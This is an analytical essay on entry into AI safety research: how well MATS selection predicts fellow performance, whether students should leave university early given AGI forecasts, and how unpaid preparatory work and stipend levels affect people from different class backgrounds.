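| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% | 14% |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 26% | 17% |

The timed coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated those admitted. The application as a whole predicted those ratings somewhat better. The application data included the coding score, education level, counts of skills at three levels of experience and, in the two later cohorts, scores from four reviewers.

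The explained variance overstates how well the features predict, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, and a regression with up to nine features will partly fit noise in a group that small. After the standard correction for this, the features explain about 0, 23 and 12 percent of the variance in the three cohorts. MATS's summary gives a figure below 25 percent for every cohort, which contradicts its own table but is about right after the correction. No feature, including education, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

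Coding ability may still matter, because mentors rate only the people MATS admitted, and this can hide a real connection, a problem known as range restriction. Suppose that performance depends equally on coding and on some unrelated strength, such as judgement, and that coding has a correlation of 0.35 with performance among all applicants. Suppose also that MATS admits the 7 percent with the highest total of the two strengths. Mediocre coders then get in only if their judgement is exceptional, so among those admitted, the better coders tend to have weaker judgement. If both strengths are normally distributed, the correlation between coding and performance drops to about 0.08. With 70 fellows, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.2 in either direction, so a real correlation of 0.08 would be indistinguishable from chance.

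MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports a similar drop for the central score, whose AUC for being ranked by at least one stream was 0.82 among all empirical applicants but 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The higher figure is partly circular, because few applicants with low scores reached a mentor who could rank them. Among 87 applicants who had already passed several rounds of selection, the central score had almost no correlation (0.05) with results on a five-hour engineering test for the joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream. Medicine has the same difficulty. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, reports that selection factors at five emergency-medicine residencies did not correlate with the performance of the doctors they admitted.

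The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors mark four qualities separately, but one overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the variation. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even as competition for places grew. But MATS commented in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that mentor ratings and coding scores have consistently increased. Perhaps the two accounts are based on different ratings. Mentors may also expect more of each new cohort, which would keep the average flat even if fellows were improving.

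The report recommends that MATS drop the timed test or give it less weight. Its data support ignoring small differences between good coders, but MATS can't tell from them what would happen if it admitted people who code badly. In winter 2023–24, MATS found that two mentors had a disproportionate share of the fellows with lower coding scores. One had turned down an applicant with a perfect score and later wished that applicants had more programming experience. MATS's winter 2027 round still includes a coding assessment, which takes three to five hours.

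### The degrees of applicants and fellows

Applicants became more highly educated between 2024 and early 2026. The shares below are for completed applications.

| Cohort | Applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total, including no college |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
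| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The apparent drop in doctorates in the last row is not evidence of a trend, because the breakdown omits a quarter of the applicants. If all of them had doctorates, the share would be 33 percent. MATS's summary of these figures describes a slow shift towards applicants with fewer formal credentials and a growing share with bachelor's degrees, but the table shows the opposite across the cohorts with nearly complete data.

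The best figures for fellows are older but come from signed MATS reports. In winter 2023–24, 28 percent of the 63 fellows had a doctorate or were working on one (10 percent had finished), 30 percent were at master's level and 38 percent at bachelor's level. In a 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes, MATS found that 20 percent of the 72 respondents had a doctorate and the rest were split equally between master's and bachelor's degrees. A doctorate was therefore not necessary then, but it is harder to say whether one improved an applicant's chances, because MATS has not published admission rates by degree.

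### When a doctorate helps and when papers will do

Researchers at AI companies and institutes state what they are looking for when they advertise for MATS fellows. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group in Berkeley, asked for a strong mathematics background and "mathematical maturity". The listing for a stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens described a background in physical science or engineering as possibly helpful but not required. MATS's *Megan Kinniment*, the page for a stream connected with METR, lists earlier research as useful but not essential and accepts independent work.

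These advertisements are for temporary training places, and permanent jobs may demand more. Kidd expects jobs to be more selective when they depend on specialist skills, knowledge or connections. But fellows from the joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream often go on to jobs at those companies or at Redwood Research, according to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, and some of them presumably have no doctorate.

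A doctorate should help most in jobs that resemble doctoral work. In summer 2026, interpretability streams gave more weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams gave more to software engineering and soft skills. A mathematician or physicist with a doctorate therefore has a clearer advantage in theory and interpretability than in building safeguards. A doctorate also gives people years to write papers and find referees, so someone who already has both gains less from another four or five years of study.

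Published work can take the place of a doctorate because it is more direct evidence of research ability. MATS tells applicants that papers, blog posts and open-source projects all count, and lists a doctorate as one way to gain research experience, alongside SPAR and independent projects. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal among the features in MATS's data. It was also the best predictor of publishing after the programme in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, though the groups were tiny and people who have published before tend to publish again.

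*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got into the OpenAI stream in autumn 2026 with a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from the University of Virginia. The applicant had no machine-learning experience on their CV and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which seemed low compared with scores other applicants had posted. But they had one paper on automated planning and two in mathematics, one of them with a well-known co-author. They spent 20 to 25 hours on essays for nine streams, and the other eight rejected them. From the interview, they got the impression that the essay had mattered most. Their acceptance shows that neither a doctorate nor a high test score is necessary, though a single case can't show which part of the application was decisive.

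### References from people in the field

In summer 2026, MATS streams ranked 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of those who did not, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* The gap was smaller for referees from academic machine learning (11.3 against 7.1 percent). Part of the first gap is misleading, because 412 applicants had no recorded referee and most of them probably left the process early. Excluding them raises the 7.2 percent to 8.9 percent, which is still far below 19.6 percent.

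MATS did not compare references directly with degrees or papers, so its data don't show that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation now outweighs both a doctorate and a publication record. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, having such a referee predicted ranking with an AUC of only 0.57, compared with 0.68 for the central score.

However, a mentor's experience of working with an applicant can outweigh everything else. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* mentions 14 people who had failed the central scoring but had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Eight of them (57 percent) were ranked, mostly by Nanda, compared with 19 percent of all empirical applicants at that stage. Nanda's training ends with a research sprint in pairs, so he had seen them do the kind of work he was selecting for.

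A referee whom the mentor knows can pass on some of this knowledge. The mentor can't tell from a six-author paper who had the idea, who fixed the code or who needed help every day. A professor the mentor doesn't know could answer those questions too, but the mentor wouldn't know how high that professor's standards were. Supervisors have little time, and a bad choice wastes much of it. MATS has written that it would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admit a weak one.

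Fellows also need their mentor's endorsement to get into the funded extension after the fellowship. In a 2025 MATS survey of roughly 100 alumni, 21 said a mentor's reference had helped their career, fewer than credited better skills (32), a stronger CV (30) or professional connections (24).

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that winter 2026 fellows with a reference from inside the field averaged 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for other fellows. If selectors were overrating these references, the fellows who had them should have done worse. However, only 32 fellows had such a reference, and two of the four qualities that mentors rate are knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, on which people already known in the field would be expected to do well. Once reviewers' scores were taken into account, having such a reference did not help predict mentors' ratings.

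References are in one respect a fairer credential than a famous university, because someone who went to an obscure college can still earn a reference in three months on a part-time project. Lacking one doesn't rule applicants out either, since 140 of the 189 ranked in summer 2026 had no referee at an AI safety organisation.

But such references are much scarcer than degrees. Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants had a reference of this kind, and a person has to find the field before anyone in it can vouch for them. MATS also chooses its mentors largely on the opinions of established experts, though it took some with lower ratings, partly to counter its advisers' biases. It scores applicants on how they rank the risks from AI, which may favour those who have already absorbed the field's views.

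Work samples are the obvious way to let outsiders compete. In summer 2026, 393 applicants took a test of research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47 percent of those in the top category and 12 percent of those marked below expectations. The results had almost no correlation with the central score (0.03), so the test could identify people whose CVs understate their ability.

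MATS flagged 24 test-takers for misusing AI, and their average score matched that of the top category. As AI gets better at such tests, remote tests will reveal less about applicants, and selectors will probably rely more on people who have watched the applicants work.

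## Leaving university early to work on AI safety

MATS and some other routes into AI safety don't require a degree, and a few students have left university to start sooner. Most of these students expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, to arrive within years. Whether leaving makes sense depends at least as much on whether the student has a job to go to as on that forecast.

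### The known cases

In August 2025, Forbes reported on students who had left Harvard and MIT early. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retells the story of Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT. Her LessWrong profile describes her as the writer of the ML Safety Newsletter and lists an issue from March 2026. Forbes also reported that Adam Kaufman had left Harvard for Redwood Research, another established AI safety organisation.

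Nobody appears to have counted the students who leave university early to work on AI safety. Nikola Jurković, who was active in Harvard's AI safety group, gives the closest thing to a count in *College life with short AGI timelines*, an essay he wrote soon after graduating. He estimates that about 10 students in Boston dropped out or took leave because of AGI over three years, though some of them may have gone to work on something other than safety. He also says that more than 100 students there are considering working on AI safety, so leaving is unusual even in one of the field's strongest student communities.

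*Arguments for and against me dropping out* (2026) sets out the reasoning of a student who had finished one year of university in Atlanta and had not decided whether to leave. The student estimated their effort on coursework at 65 percent of full capacity in the first semester and 40 percent in the second, and expected perhaps 15 percent in the coming one. Short timelines (forecasts that AGI will come soon) were among the main reasons for leaving, though the student called this belief "pretty unprincipled". The student also worried about being too immature to contribute much, had no concrete plan beyond general, mostly non-technical work, and hoped to decide by the end of the year.

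Other students want to leave because of AI but not because of safety. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, a member of the class of 2028 writes about thinking of dropping out because AI might ruin the job market for computer science graduates. A count of students who mention AI when they leave would include those who leave for this reason.

### How much two years matter

Jurković told Forbes that if AI will soon automate someone's career, every year at college shortens an already short career. His essay applies the same reasoning to individual courses. A student who expects to work for 40 years can take a wide range of hard courses, because they will have decades to use the knowledge and nobody knows which parts will be useful. But each demanding course takes up whole percentage points of a career expected to last less than ten years.

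In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers on AI safety and other existential risks, the median date by which respondents gave AGI a 50 percent chance was 2033. For a student with two years left, finishing the degree would take 29 percent of the seven years until then, compared with 5 percent of a 40-year career.

The student gives up two years of full-time work in both cases. The difference is how long she has to benefit from the degree. Suppose that she has T years left and that a degree would raise her useful output by a share b in every later year. Finishing gives her (T − 2)(1 + b) years' worth of work and leaving gives her T, so finishing is better if

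b > 2 / (T − 2)

| Years of work left (T) | Share taken by two years of study | Increase in output needed to justify finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 20% | 25% |
| 7 | 29% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |

The last row matches Jurković's guess in 2025 that AGI was perhaps four years away. With four years left, a degree would have to double her output to be worth the time, which is hard to believe. An increase of 40 percent is more plausible than it sounds, because "output" includes the chance of having a safety job. A degree that raised that chance from 50 to 70 percent would be enough.

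AGI may also arrive well after the median forecast date. If the student thinks a seven-year career and a 40-year career equally likely, a degree needs to raise her output by only 9 percent to justify staying, because most of her expected working years are in the long career. People who favour leaving can reply that work done shortly before AGI matters far more than work done when AGI is decades away. If each year in the short career counts for ten in the long one, the threshold rises to 25 percent, so two students with the same forecast can reach different decisions about leaving.

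Forecasts can also change a lot during a degree. Jurković's median estimate was 20 years when he started at Harvard and three in his final year, and it has since risen to five. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely because hallucinations and reasoning errors remained unsolved. AI has become much better at reasoning since then, which weakens his objection. But even students who disagree with Marcus may want some protection in case they are wrong. A commenter on *Arguments for and against me dropping out* called a respectable degree and access to the usual graduate recruitment a "pretty good insurance policy" if timelines turn out to be longer.

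The same commenter suggested that a bright student who chose courses carefully might get good marks in mathematics or economics on about 15 hours a week. Over two academic years of 30 weeks each, that comes to 900 hours, less than half a normal working year. Finishing the degree would then take about 6 percent of the working time in the seven years, if the student could spend the rest on useful safety work.

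Jurković did something similar by designing his own major, because computer science and statistics had time-consuming requirements. He estimates that this freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. He now thinks he went slightly too far and wishes he had taken more advanced statistics, which his current work often requires.

### Leaving with and without an offer

When friends asked Jurković whether they should drop out, he asked them what they would do instead. He was enthusiastic if they had a full-time job in AI safety and hesitant if they planned to study alone and look for one. He calls school "a great waiting room", because students can build skills and apply repeatedly without a gap in their CV, then leave when they get a job or a place on a programme such as MATS. A commenter on *Dropping out isn't a plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly supports people who leave because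 an alignment organisation wants them, but thinks many students who are not yet good enough to be hired should stay.

This advice is sound because students can apply while enrolled. For example, ten students might each have a 30 percent chance of an offer within a year if they apply from university, and 40 percent if they leave first and have more time to prepare. On average, leaving first would get one more of them an offer, but six would have neither a job nor a place at university. Those who stayed and didn't get an offer would be a year closer to graduating.

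Beginners' real chances are probably lower, since they may need years of preparation before anyone will hire them. A student who has completed a good project with a mentor is in a much better position than one who has only read the arguments.

A leave of absence suits many of those who do get an offer, because they can take the job and return to university if it ends or their view of AI timelines changes. It makes particular sense for fellowships, which are temporary. Students in other fields use it too. *Three students reflect on decisions to leave Stanford* (Chan, 2026) describes a second-year student who plans to take leave to run a company that digitises hospitals and clinics in East Africa. Only some universities allow long or indefinite leaves, so it is safer to get the terms in writing before accepting a job.

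Students who left without taking formal leave may also be able to return, even much later. *Should I finish my Bachelor's degree* is by someone who left university in 2013, worked in software and later considered going back for the eight remaining courses, which would take two semesters. Even after years of professional experience, the writer saw some value in the degree, partly because finishing it would be an easy way to explain a gap in employment to a future employer.

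### Why famous examples mislead

Some of the field's most influential people have no university degree, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught co-founder of MIRI, and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability and a co-founder of Anthropic.

Olah's route into AI research depended partly on chance. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an 80,000 Hours interview from 2021, he says that he first left university in Toronto to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave people under 20 a grant of $100,000 to work on their own projects for two years. He spent about the first year on 3D printing and then turned to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah visited research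 groups and gave a talk at Google, which offered him an internship that lasted two years.

He had an unusual mentor and a grant, and the field was small and growing quickly, which he says made it easier to enter. An equally able student who left university today would face far more competition, as the number of applicants to MATS shows.

Olah is also easier to hear about than people who left, failed to find research work and took another job, but estimating the odds of success requires counting both. In a rough comparison from business, Chan says that about 5 percent of the founders of "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) dropped out of college, against a general dropout rate of 4 percent. If these figures are right, dropouts are only about 1.3 times as likely as other people to found such a company, and almost none will. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because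 far more than 4 percent of American students leave without a degree, so the comparison group must be narrow. If the dropout rate were above 5 percent, dropouts would be less likely than graduates to found a unicorn.

The success of Thiel fellows doesn't show whether leaving university early helped them, because the fellowship chose people who were already exceptional. Olah noticed that many of those who thrived had completed substantial software or science projects beforehand, and that some had finished an undergraduate degree before they turned 20. A better study would compare fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place and stayed at university, though it would measure the combined effect of leaving, receiving $100,000 and winning a prestigious award. The award mattered more to Olah than the money, because the adults in his life, who had opposed his plans, accepted them once somebody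 had backed him.

Studies of dropouts in general include many people who left because they were short of money, ill or failing their courses. If these dropouts earn less later, that is weak evidence about how a healthy student with good marks would fare after leaving for a research job.

### Advice from employers and critics

Olah himself tells almost everyone who writes to him to go to university. He thinks doing well outside it takes a great deal of self-discipline, and he suggests that people test theirs by asking whether they have already finished a large project of their own without anyone making them. The test is useful because students can take it while still enrolled.

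Some people at AI companies are much more in favour of leaving early. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said on a podcast in November 2026 that promising students should drop out and join the leading AI companies now, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. Brown had hired people before their final year of study and found their work exceptional. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told technology interns that four years is too long for college, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026).

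Brown's experience is good evidence that a student who can already get such a job may not need the final year. It doesn't show whether students without an offer need that year, because Brown was describing people OpenAI had chosen to hire. AI companies also gain from recruiting talented people early, while a recruit who doesn't work out is left without a degree. Brown has a doctorate, and explained that this training came before the current boom in AI.

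Frazier (2026) argues in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as AI companies draw students and professors out of universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. This objection applies less to someone like Blair, who went to a nonprofit. It applies most to students who might otherwise have become independent academics or regulators. They also have more to lose personally, since some policy jobs require a law degree.

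### Who can afford to leave

Foreign students often can't realistically leave early. Jurković thinks he would probably have left by his third year if he had been American, but he needed a bachelor's degree to stay in the United States. Olah says that almost all American work visas require one. He entered on a visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which a 20-year-old with one or two projects is unlikely to qualify for. A leave of absence doesn't help, since a student on leave still has no degree.

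Olah's test also requires that people be able to support themselves. A student whose parents can pay the rent during a year of unsuccessful applications risks a delay, while one with loans and no such help may have to take the first job available and give up on research. A salaried offer removes much of this difference, which is another reason to wait for one.

Leaving can also be lonely. Olah lost many chances to form friendships and romantic relationships, a loss he says he did not understand at the time. At Harvard, by contrast, Jurković's friends helped one another get the jobs they wanted. He says the ten seconds he spent messaging a friend to apply to MATS were among the most useful of his life.

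## Unpaid work, low pay and class background

Most of the leading AI safety fellowships pay at least as much as a typical first graduate job. The earlier steps, which produce the projects and references that help people win a place, are mostly unpaid. A lack of money therefore holds people back mainly before they reach a fellowship.

### What it costs to become a strong applicant

The part-time programme SPAR said in early 2025 that it did not pay participants. For spring 2026, it advertised prizes, which had totalled $7,000 the year before, but no wages. The prize money would have come to about $23 each if split equally among the 309 participants Kairos counted in autumn 2025.

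In January 2026 SPAR allowed up to 40 hours of work a week. Even at the more usual limit of 20, a project takes about 260 hours. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the median wage of recent American graduates at about $60,000 in 2024, or $29 an hour. At that wage, a participant gives up roughly $7,500 worth of time.

AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends when it invited proposals for its January to April 2026 round. Its organisers said any late grant would go only to participants in low-income countries. According to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, each team member was expected to work 10 hours a week, or about 140 hours over 14 weeks.

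Bootcamps are cheaper to attend, but they still take people away from paid work. ML4Good, a nine-day camp, provides teaching, beds and meals. Participants pay for their own travel, with some help for those who need it. Neither ML4Good nor ARENA advertises a wage, so someone with a $60,000 salary who took five weeks of unpaid leave for ARENA would lose about $4,600 in take-home pay.

Applying also takes time. MATS estimated that its autumn 2026 application took one or two hours, but the successful applicant to the OpenAI stream spent 20 to 25 hours on essays alone. Some programmes also set long tests. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* is unusual in advertising a paid work test.

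Applicants then wait months for a programme to start. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 programme on 6 September, four and a half months before the start. At GovAI the gap was six months, with decisions due in October. People who miss a round may wait even longer. In January 2026, Kairos expected no further SPAR round until the autumn. Applicants without savings need a job for these months and may have to leave it when the programme starts.

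### What the fellowships pay

In autumn 2026 MATS paid a stipend of $5,000 a month for 10 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend alone is an annual rate of $60,000, the same as the median recent graduate's wage. For winter 2027 MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and extended the program to 12 weeks.

Two programmes pay more. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, based in Berkeley, offered its 2026 cohort $8,400 a month. Anthropic offered its 2026 security fellows $3,850 a week, an annual rate of about $200,000, and the University of Chicago's listing, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, gives the same rate for the company's wider scheme. Opportunity Desk (2026), a listings site, gives a lower figure for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's summer fellowship.

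British programmes pay less. GovAI and ERA both offer about £1,000 a week. *London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs Winter 2027 (£15,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a 13-week programme in which small teams take a project to publication. Pivotal Research, also in London, has separate rates for fellows and senior fellows. The table gives the rates these programmes advertised for 2026 and early 2027.

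| Programme | Pay | Length | Pay per week | Other support includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | 10 weeks | $1,150 | Housing, meals, travel |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 a month | 12 weeks | $1,480 | Housing, meals, travel |
| Astra | $8,400 a month | 5 months | $1,940 | Shared meals |
| Anthropic | $3,850 a week | 4 months | $3,850 | Benefits that vary by country |
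| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $10,000 | 9 weeks | $1,110 | Weekday lunches and dinners |
| GovAI | £12,000 | 3 months | £1,000 | Travel, weekday lunches |
| ERA | £10,000 | 10 weeks | £1,000 | Travel, meals in working hours |
| LASR Labs | £15,000 | 13 weeks | £1,150 | |
| Pivotal Research | £6,000 or £8,000 | 9 weeks | £670 or £890 | Travel, weekday meals, £2,000 towards housing for people outside London |

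A rate of £1,000 a week is equivalent to £52,000 a year, well above Britain's median full-time pay of about £39,000 in 2025. Pivotal's lower rate is equivalent to about £35,000. But a ten-week fellow at ERA receives £10,000 in total, so their income for the year depends heavily on what they earn after the fellowship ends.

Many fellows now have paid work after their fellowship. MATS pays $7,680 a month during its extension, so a winter fellow who stayed for another six months would receive about $63,800 in just under nine months. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) reports that about 70 percent of Pivotal's recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. ERA offers its best fellows at least six more months. For fellows who get an extension, gaps between fellowships are therefore a smaller problem than the gap before the first one.

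Moving is harder for people who still have costs at home. A fellow with a family in another city may still pay rent there while MATS houses them in Berkeley. MATS and GovAI help foreign fellows with visas, but Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows.

### Two budgets for the same year

Anna and Clare are two invented American graduates of equal ability. Both spend nine months studying, doing a SPAR project, applying and waiting. They then join MATS for 12 weeks on the winter 2027 stipend, which pays each of them about $17,700.

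Anna lives with her parents, who pay for her food and health insurance. She has no debt and spends $400 a month on everything else.

Clare shares a rented flat with her mother, who can't work. Her rent, including utilities, is $1,487 a month, the Census Bureau's national median for 2024. Food costs $546, the maximum federal food benefit for two people in fiscal year 2026. She borrowed $27,000, the most a dependent student can normally take in federal loans over a four-year degree, and repays about $300 a month at 6 percent interest over ten years. Transport, insurance and everything else come to an assumed $500. She spends about $2,830 a month in all.

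The third column shows what happens if Clare works during the nine months, earning the median graduate wage of $60,000 a year, or roughly $4,000 a month after tax. Her spending falls slightly at MATS because the program provides her meals, though not her mother's. The budgets leave out tax on the stipend.

| | Anna | Clare without a job | Clare with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, months 1–9 | $0 | $0 | $36,000 |
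| Spending, months 1–9 | $3,600 | $25,500 | $25,500 |
| Balance before MATS | −$3,600 | −$25,500 | +$10,500 |
| MATS stipend | $17,700 | $17,700 | $17,700 |
| Spending, months 10–12 | $1,200 | $7,700 | $7,700 |
| Balance after twelve months | +$12,900 | −$15,500 | +$20,500 |
| Hours for study and research before MATS | 1,560 | up to 1,560 | 390 |

Without a job, Clare needs $25,500 before MATS pays her anything, and the stipend doesn't repay it. Debt is the smallest part of the problem. Federal borrowers can usually reduce or postpone their payments while their income is low, but that would save her at most $3,600 over the year, and she would still have to cover her rent and her mother's living costs.

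Clare has a job and finishes the year with more money than Anna, who gave up $36,000 in take-home pay to study full-time. But after work and looking after her mother, Clare has only about 10 hours a week for research, compared with Anna's 40. She would need three years to put in the hours Anna works in nine months. If they apply in the same round, Anna will probably have more to show, and a mentor comparing their applications may conclude that she is the better researcher.

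A larger stipend would do little to change this. If a candidate has a chance *p* of winning a stipend *S* and must first spend *C*, her expected balance is

p · S − C

MATS's latest stipend rise of $1,400 a month adds about $3,900 to *S* over 12 weeks. For a candidate with a 20 percent chance of a place, it adds less than $800 to the expected balance, and she would receive the money only after covering *C*. Borrowing $25,500 might be a reasonable risk for Clare, because a successful career would be worth far more than the stipend. But she would struggle to get a bank to lend on the chance of a fellowship.

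People cover the cost of this stage in different ways. Funded doctoral students can write papers as part of their work, and undergraduates can do a project in term time while loans or parents cover their living costs. Clay's profiles also suggest that many fellows enter without having done an earlier programme. Anthropic says its fellows don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine-learning experience. These routes help people who can already show their ability, but when thousands apply, those who have had time to produce good work still have an advantage.

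People often tell rejected applicants to stop applying and do useful work for free. This can be good advice for someone like Anna. They usually add that it requires savings, and one suggestion is to save enough to last at least six months longer than the plan seems to need. Some newcomers have still felt pressure to leave a job or degree to prove their commitment, even when their families depended on them.

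### What is known about class

Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI safety researchers' socioeconomic background, meaning the income, education and occupations of the families they grew up in. The best available evidence is about related groups.

The nearest figure is from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which asked effective altruists whether they were in the first generation of their family to attend university. In the whole sample, 17.2 percent were, compared with 20.5 percent of respondents in the UK and 11.5 percent of those living in the United States. In 2011–12, 33 percent of students in American higher education had parents who had not attended college.

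The American comparison probably overstates the gap. The share of first-generation students had been falling, so it may have been below 33 percent by 2020, and some respondents had studied in other countries. Effective altruists are also unusually likely to have attended elite universities, which admit fewer first-generation students. But the share at Harvard was about 15 percent, compared with 11.5 percent among the survey's American respondents. The respondents therefore look at least as privileged as Harvard's students, though the difference is too small to show that they are more privileged.

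Rethink Priorities also asked respondents how often money or unstable employment had been a major worry in their childhoods, and only a small minority said often or always. There is no standard general-population figure to compare this with, and the answers partly reflect how anxious people are.

Academic research, which draws on similar degrees, shows how large class differences can be. For a 2022 paper, Allison Morgan and colleagues surveyed 7,204 American professors in eight disciplines. Professors were up to 25 times as likely as other Americans to have a parent with a doctorate. The share with such a parent had hardly changed in 50 years and was nearly twice as high at the most prestigious universities. Professors' childhood homes were less unusual in income, with an estimated median about 24 percent above the general public's. Knowing how research careers work may therefore matter as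 much as money.

Anna Stansbury and Robert Schultz found a similar pattern among economists. Of the US-born people who earned economics doctorates between 2010 and 2018, 65 percent had a parent with a graduate degree and 14 percent were first-generation students. Across all subjects, the figures were 50 and 26 percent. Economics is a quantitative subject whose best-known departments recruit heavily from selective universities, so it may resemble AI safety more than academia as a whole does.

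Class differences can also persist after people enter a profession. In the National Science Foundation's survey of doctorate holders, first-generation graduates were 13 percent less likely to gain tenure at a research-intensive university than people from the same doctoral programme who had a parent with a master's or professional degree. Differences in research output explained less than a third of the gap. Unequal access to contacts could have a similar effect in AI safety, where a reference from someone in the field can matter a lot.

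Unpaid internships are the closest parallel to unpaid research projects. The Sutton Trust, a British charity that studies social mobility, reported in 2025 that 55 percent of graduates from middle-class families had done an internship, compared with 36 percent of those from working-class families. Pay can't explain the whole gap, since some internships pay well and middle-class families often have better contacts. But the gap makes it likely that programmes such as SPAR lose some able people who can't afford to work unpaid.

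It would not be hard to survey AI safety researchers about their class backgrounds. The American Sociological Association already publishes its members' class backgrounds, most recently in *Social Class Background (2025)* (2026). A MATS cohort of about 120 fellows would be large enough for a rough answer. If 33 percent of fellows in general were first-generation students, the share in a cohort of that size would usually be within about eight percentage points of 33 percent, so a result near 11 percent would be clear evidence that the general share was lower. Surveying applicants as well would show whether working-class candidates don't apply or apply and are rejected.

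### What would help

Some of the best evidence on stipends comes from MATS, which asked alumni after its summer 2023 programme for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35 percent would have taken part unpaid. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which would still have been enough for 85 percent of the alumni and allowed it to take about 18 more fellows.

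MATS recognised that the survey could not include people whom a low stipend had kept away. Some of the alumni who would have accepted very little had savings or a job to go back to. The result shows that a stipend for everyone goes largely to people who would have come for less, but not how many others need the money. The winter 2027 stipend is again equivalent to $40 an hour, not adjusted for inflation.

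Money might do more good at an earlier stage. Raising the stipend from $5,000 to $6,400 a month costs about $465,000 for a 12-week cohort of 120. The same sum would give 155 people doing part-time projects $3,000 each. On a $60,000 salary, $3,000 would replace one day's pay a week for three months, so someone in Clare's position could work four days a week and spend the fifth on research.

AI Safety Camp has proposed something similar on a smaller scale, with stipends of $1,500 for each research lead and $1,000 for each team member, but only for those who said it would help their work. The organisers argued that stipends make people more committed and free them from side jobs. But $1,000 for 140 hours is only about $7 an hour, slightly less than the American federal minimum wage. The money buys more in poorer countries, and the organisers planned to pay team members there first.

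The camp has struggled to fund even this. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen sought money for organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 of tools and computing per project, but listed no stipends for participants. In another appeal, the camp set aside part of a donor's matching funds to pay stipends to people on low incomes.

Career transition grants pay for a period of study or job-hunting, so they can cover the months before a fellowship. Coefficient Giving has offered such grants for self-study, unpaid internships and time to explore a new career. Clare would need about $25,500 to spend nine months preparing full-time. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of recipients with similar unfunded applicants, so there is little evidence on how many recipients would have entered the field anyway. Funders could reasonably start by following up the applicants just above and just below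 their cut-off.

Remote and part-time programmes remove the cost of moving and let people keep their jobs. SPAR's autumn 2025 participants lived in 55 countries, which is good evidence of geographical reach but doesn't show their families' incomes. OpenAI lets its safety fellows work remotely and pays them a monthly stipend, which would suit someone who can't leave a dependent parent.

Remote programmes can look very cheap because participants bear much of the cost through unpaid work. In a fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp quoted a preliminary estimate that it produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it spent. It had commissioned the estimate from Arb Research, a consultancy. At $29 an hour, 140 hours of unpaid work is worth about $4,000. If one participant in ten became a researcher, participants would do about $40,000 of unpaid work for each new researcher, more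 than the camp itself spent.

### Whom to fund

Paying everyone who wants to try would be a poor use of scarce money. Giving $3,000 a month for six months to each of the 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 would cost about $40 million, not far short of the $50 million that Kairos raised for two years. MATS made about 120 offers in that round, so the grants would cost about $330,000 per offer. Most recipients would not get a place, and some of those who did would have managed without the grant.

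Grants to applicants also create no new mentors or jobs. If the number of fellowship places stays the same, every person who gets in because of a grant displaces someone else, and research benefits only to the extent that the new fellow is better than the person displaced. That benefit may be close to zero for an average applicant, but it could be large for someone with unusual ability who has never had time to show it.

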